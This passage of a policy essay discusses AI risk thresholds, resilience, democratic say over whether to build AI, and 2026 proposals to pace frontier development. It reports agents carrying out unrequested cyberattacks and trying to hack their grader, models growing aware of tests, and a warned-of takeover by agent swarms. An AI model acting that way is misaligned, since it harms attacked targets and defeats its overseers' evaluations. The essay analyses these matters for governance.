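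However, the records lose their value when attackers can do something new. For example, no insurer has figures for the kind of attack that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Thresholds work much better for biological misuse, at least when the safeguard is cheap. Suppose a developer's filters cost £20 million a year, including the trouble they cause honest biologists, and a successful attack would do £200 billion of damage. The filters are worth having if they cut the yearly chance of an attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. If one expert thinks they would cut it by 0.1 points and another by 1 point, both should support the filters, and they don't need to settle their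 disagreement first.

Suppose the only effective safeguard is a pause that costs £1 billion a year. The pause is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance by more than 1 in 200, so the two experts give opposite advice. The missing probability matters most when the response is expensive, and a halt is the most expensive response a threshold can trigger.

Loss of control is harder still, because people disagree even about events that have already happened. In the 2026 OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts many AI models), a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei takes this as a warning, because agents with similar motives and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. Someone else could see it as one company's security failure that hurt nobody and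 did minimal economic damage, which would call for quite different policies.

A capability threshold helps with this hazard only while a model lacks the dangerous ability. A model that cannot hack cannot hack its way out of its developer's control, whatever its training has led it to pursue. Once a model can hack, the risk depends on how it will behave, which a test of ability does not measure. Tests of behaviour are also becoming less reliable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Stirling's advice for ignorance, which is to monitor closely and take reversible steps, is a better guide here than any test score.

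### Should the thresholds become probabilities?

Many specialists in risk management regard the thresholds as unfinished work. Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier safety practices often do not match established risk management and may undermine it. They separate problems caused by a lack of scientific agreement from those caused by companies failing to do what everybody already agrees on. For example, a company can hardly be blamed for not knowing how many people are planning a biological attack, since nobody knows, but it has less excuse for never stating what level of risk it would accept.

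Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a harsher version of this argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and write mainly about military uses. They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning that the companies borrow engineering terms such as "safety case" and loosen their definitions. They take Chauncey Starr as their model. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year among 10,000 people, the same figure that HSE later used for the public. Starr held that in a democratic society the technologist's job ends with estimating the risk and society decides how much of it to bear, whereas companies that build AI and also choose the limit do both.

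The demand is convincing for a system with a defined task. An army that buys a program to identify targets can measure how often the program mistakes a bus for a tank and compare that rate with a limit that ministers have set. General-purpose models are more difficult because, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, safety standards begin with a product's intended use. A model that writes poems, code and legal letters has no single type of failure to count, and its most dangerous uses are ones that nobody intended.

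Defenders of the present approach think it suits such a technology. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, argued in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that people who disagree about when a dangerous ability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. A sceptic who expects no such ability for decades gives up almost nothing by signing, and a pessimist gets a promise of action if the ability appears. This is an advantage over a risk limit, which neither could use without first estimating the risk.

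The agreement is easiest to make while the ability seems distant. When the ability arrives, the sceptic has to honour the agreement, and by then may have competitors to worry about. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause as its models were approaching the thresholds. A commitment made under uncertainty needs somebody other than the company to enforce it, and Karnofsky's argument is compatible with Khlaaf and Myers West's on this point.

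### Resilience instead of prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, agree that nobody can put useful probabilities on AI catastrophes, but they doubt that models are the best target for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that policymakers should aim for resilience, a society's capacity to limit the damage when something goes wrong and to recover from it. They want measures that would help in many possible futures, in the spirit of Stirling's advice on uncertainty and ignorance.

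In an earlier essay they gave the example of fraudulent emails. A request for a persuasive message from a bank doesn't reveal whether a bank or a thief will send it. Training the model to refuse such requests would annoy honest customers and barely hinder thieves, who could write the message in other ways. Email providers can block fraud more effectively because they see who sent a message and where its links lead. The same reasoning favours patching the faulty software in the earlier example and, in biology, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

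Resilience works less well when an attack spreads faster than a society can respond. A software company can send out a patch within days, but a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, and people die in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI to change the economy over decades, which would leave plenty of time to adapt. That expectation looks much less secure now that AI is speeding up its own development. Their argument for strong defences still holds, since good defences make a country safer however fast AI develops, but a faster pace strengthens the case for measures aimed at the models as well.

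Governments can combine the two approaches, for example by both screening DNA orders and filtering models. Resilience also needs less agreement between rivals. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can restore them after an attack that used any company's model, even if that company ignored every threshold.

### Whether to build, and for whom

Other critics object that thresholds help a company decide how to build a model safely but don't require anyone to ask whether to build it or who will benefit. Jack Stilgoe, one of the scholars who set out the four dimensions of responsible innovation, made this point in *Science* in 2023. He proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human, with a test named after Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who built an early chatbot and came to distrust the uses of computers, asked in the 1970s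 who benefits from technological progress and who its victims are, and even a very capable machine could do badly on those questions.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in the same journal that year that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count and whose values a safe system should follow. Even if a model obeyed its developer perfectly, the developer's wishes might not be good.

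Suppose a company builds a model that can do all the work of a customer service office but stays below every threshold for weapons, hacking and AI research. The company can release it immediately. Its frontier safety policy gives the office staff, the callers and the town that depends on the office no say at any stage, even if most of them would rather the company had worked on something else.

A fuller version of risk management would partly meet this objection. Ziosi and colleagues point out that organisations following the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk framework are meant to specify why they are developing a system and who has a stake in it. But each organisation writes its own answer, and nobody has the power to reject it.

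### The Statement on Superintelligence

Prominent people in AI have publicly called for a pause or a slowdown since 2023, and some of their recent proposals bear directly on the critics' objection. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, at least until there is broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

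The condition of public support gives people a way to refuse a technology that scientists have judged safe, which no company's threshold does. The condition resembles the "fourth hurdle" that critics of genetically modified crops once wanted.

The statement does not specify how anyone would measure public support, in which countries, or for what. In the institute's own survey of American adults, nearly two-thirds thought that superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The first group might accept a safe system but the second would not, so the combined figure does not show how the public would vote once scientists were satisfied.

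A ban also leaves mostly open what AI is for. In *Keep The Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, goes further and asks what people should build instead. Aguirre wants powerful tools that help people with particular tasks, and would avoid systems that combine high intelligence with broad abilities and the freedom to act alone.

### Pacing the frontier

Employees of frontier AI companies have focused on the pace of development. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory mentioned the need to ensure that AI serves the public interest in a comment, but the request itself covers only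 the means of slowing down.

In September, Pachocki argued that no laboratory should keep scaling up at maximum speed, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). A few days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for a slower pace: AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do. The essay proposes that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that pacing would not mean halting training.

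Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Anthropic acted on its own, postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

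OpenAI's proposals go further in that they concern how capable AI should become. Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to cross certain limits until people had better ways of understanding and monitoring AI. One measure would be perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of this number falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural.

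Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and thanks OpenAI for publishing scores that help its competitors. Davidmanheim points out that a limit would depend on how each company divides text into tokens, the fragments that models process. Suppose two models predict text equally well, each scoring a total of 1.4 per word. The first divides an average word into two tokens, so it scores 0.7 per token and reaches a limit of 0.7. The second uses 1.4 tokens per word, so it scores 1 and can continue. OpenAI's staff replied that this was easy to adjust for. A commenter on the post raised the harder objection that the limit would cover only the first stage of training, and companies could keep improving their models in later stages or accumulate better algorithms to use when the limit rose.

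On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* put the idea in a broader context. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle, since a company could fail to prove its safeguards adequate, but it is a fair description until somebody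 sets a numerical limit and names who will check it.

One test of whether these proposals open the purposes of AI to debate is whether they could stop a safe system that most people did not want.

| Proposal | What would change | Who would decide | Could it stop a safe but unwanted system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions are met | Scientists and the public, by no stated procedure | Yes |
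| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI research | The US government and other countries | No |
| Amodei's essays, September and November 2026 | Outside evaluators, tests and speed limits | Companies at first, then legislators | No |
| OpenAI's proposals, November 2026 | Limits on how far AI surpasses people | Developers jointly, with "society" deciding how far | Perhaps |

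OpenAI is a possible case because Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and that people must make "deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build". In a separate statement of its principles, OpenAI also expects periods when it will have to solve serious "societal problems" with governments before going further. OpenAI doesn't describe a procedure for making these choices or for solving these problems with governments.

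Amodei's essay lists more time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, because "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Collingridge would have approved of gaining time while a technology is still easy to change. But people need more than time to take part in a decision. Nobody has said who will convene the discussion, and a 14-day wait is too short to select a citizens' panel. Amodei's wording also covers only the technology's use, which leaves the decision to build it with the companies.

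In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) raises a different worry about that arrangement. He argues that outside evaluators in banks are effective because governments put them there and can impose heavy fines, and that evaluators who worked beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei had already asked governments to require other companies to accept evaluators, and in November he included evaluators in the outline for legislation, so his position is closer to Karpf's than the article suggests. The two men still disagree about whether the industry should draft the rules.

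### What the developers reply

Amodei directly answers the question of whether to build AI, which he recalls as "haunting" when he was deciding whether to enter the field. He argues in the second essay that the size of the danger depends on people's choices, so the question is "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. The decision to build then depends on Anthropic's own judgment of whether careful work can do this.

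Developers also reply that rivals will build AI anyway, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. This is a strong reason against one company stopping alone, but a weaker one against a joint limit. The developers who call for joint limits evidently think one is possible, though The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that getting every frontier developer to agree is difficult. Competition also doesn't determine who benefits. A company can offer its medical tools cheaply to poor countries, or warn a town before automating its largest employer, whatever its competitors do.

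The benefits of AI are the developers' best argument. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and every year of delay could mean similar deaths. Critics who ask what AI is for have to count those deaths, as Sunstein would insist. But citing cures is also a claim about what AI is for, so critics can ask whether superintelligence is the best way to get them. Aguirre thinks that more limited tools would provide most of the benefits. Recent experience counts against that view, since Claude, the general-purpose model that Anthropic sells to the public, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Critics can still ask why a system that is good at mathematics should also be free to act alone.

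The third reply is that a company should not decide what society is for. OpenAI writes that no company or oligopoly should control "the basic architecture of human society". Starr would have agreed, and so would most of the critics, who do not want Altman or Amodei to choose everyone's future, even after a consultation. In practice, the companies choose purposes whenever they decide what to build next. OpenAI's stated purposes, empowering people broadly and spreading the benefits of AI, are attractive, but the public did not elect the people who chose them.

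If legislatures are responsible for judging a technology's purposes, they need the power to consider them. The American laws on frontier models deal with catastrophic risk and transparency. Amodei's outline for a federal law covers risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Mowshowitz reports, with approval, that Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. None of the five parts would let a legislature refuse a model because people did not want it. A government that objected to a safe model would be looking for a danger to justify a refusal it had other reasons to make, as France was with genetically modified maize in 2008.
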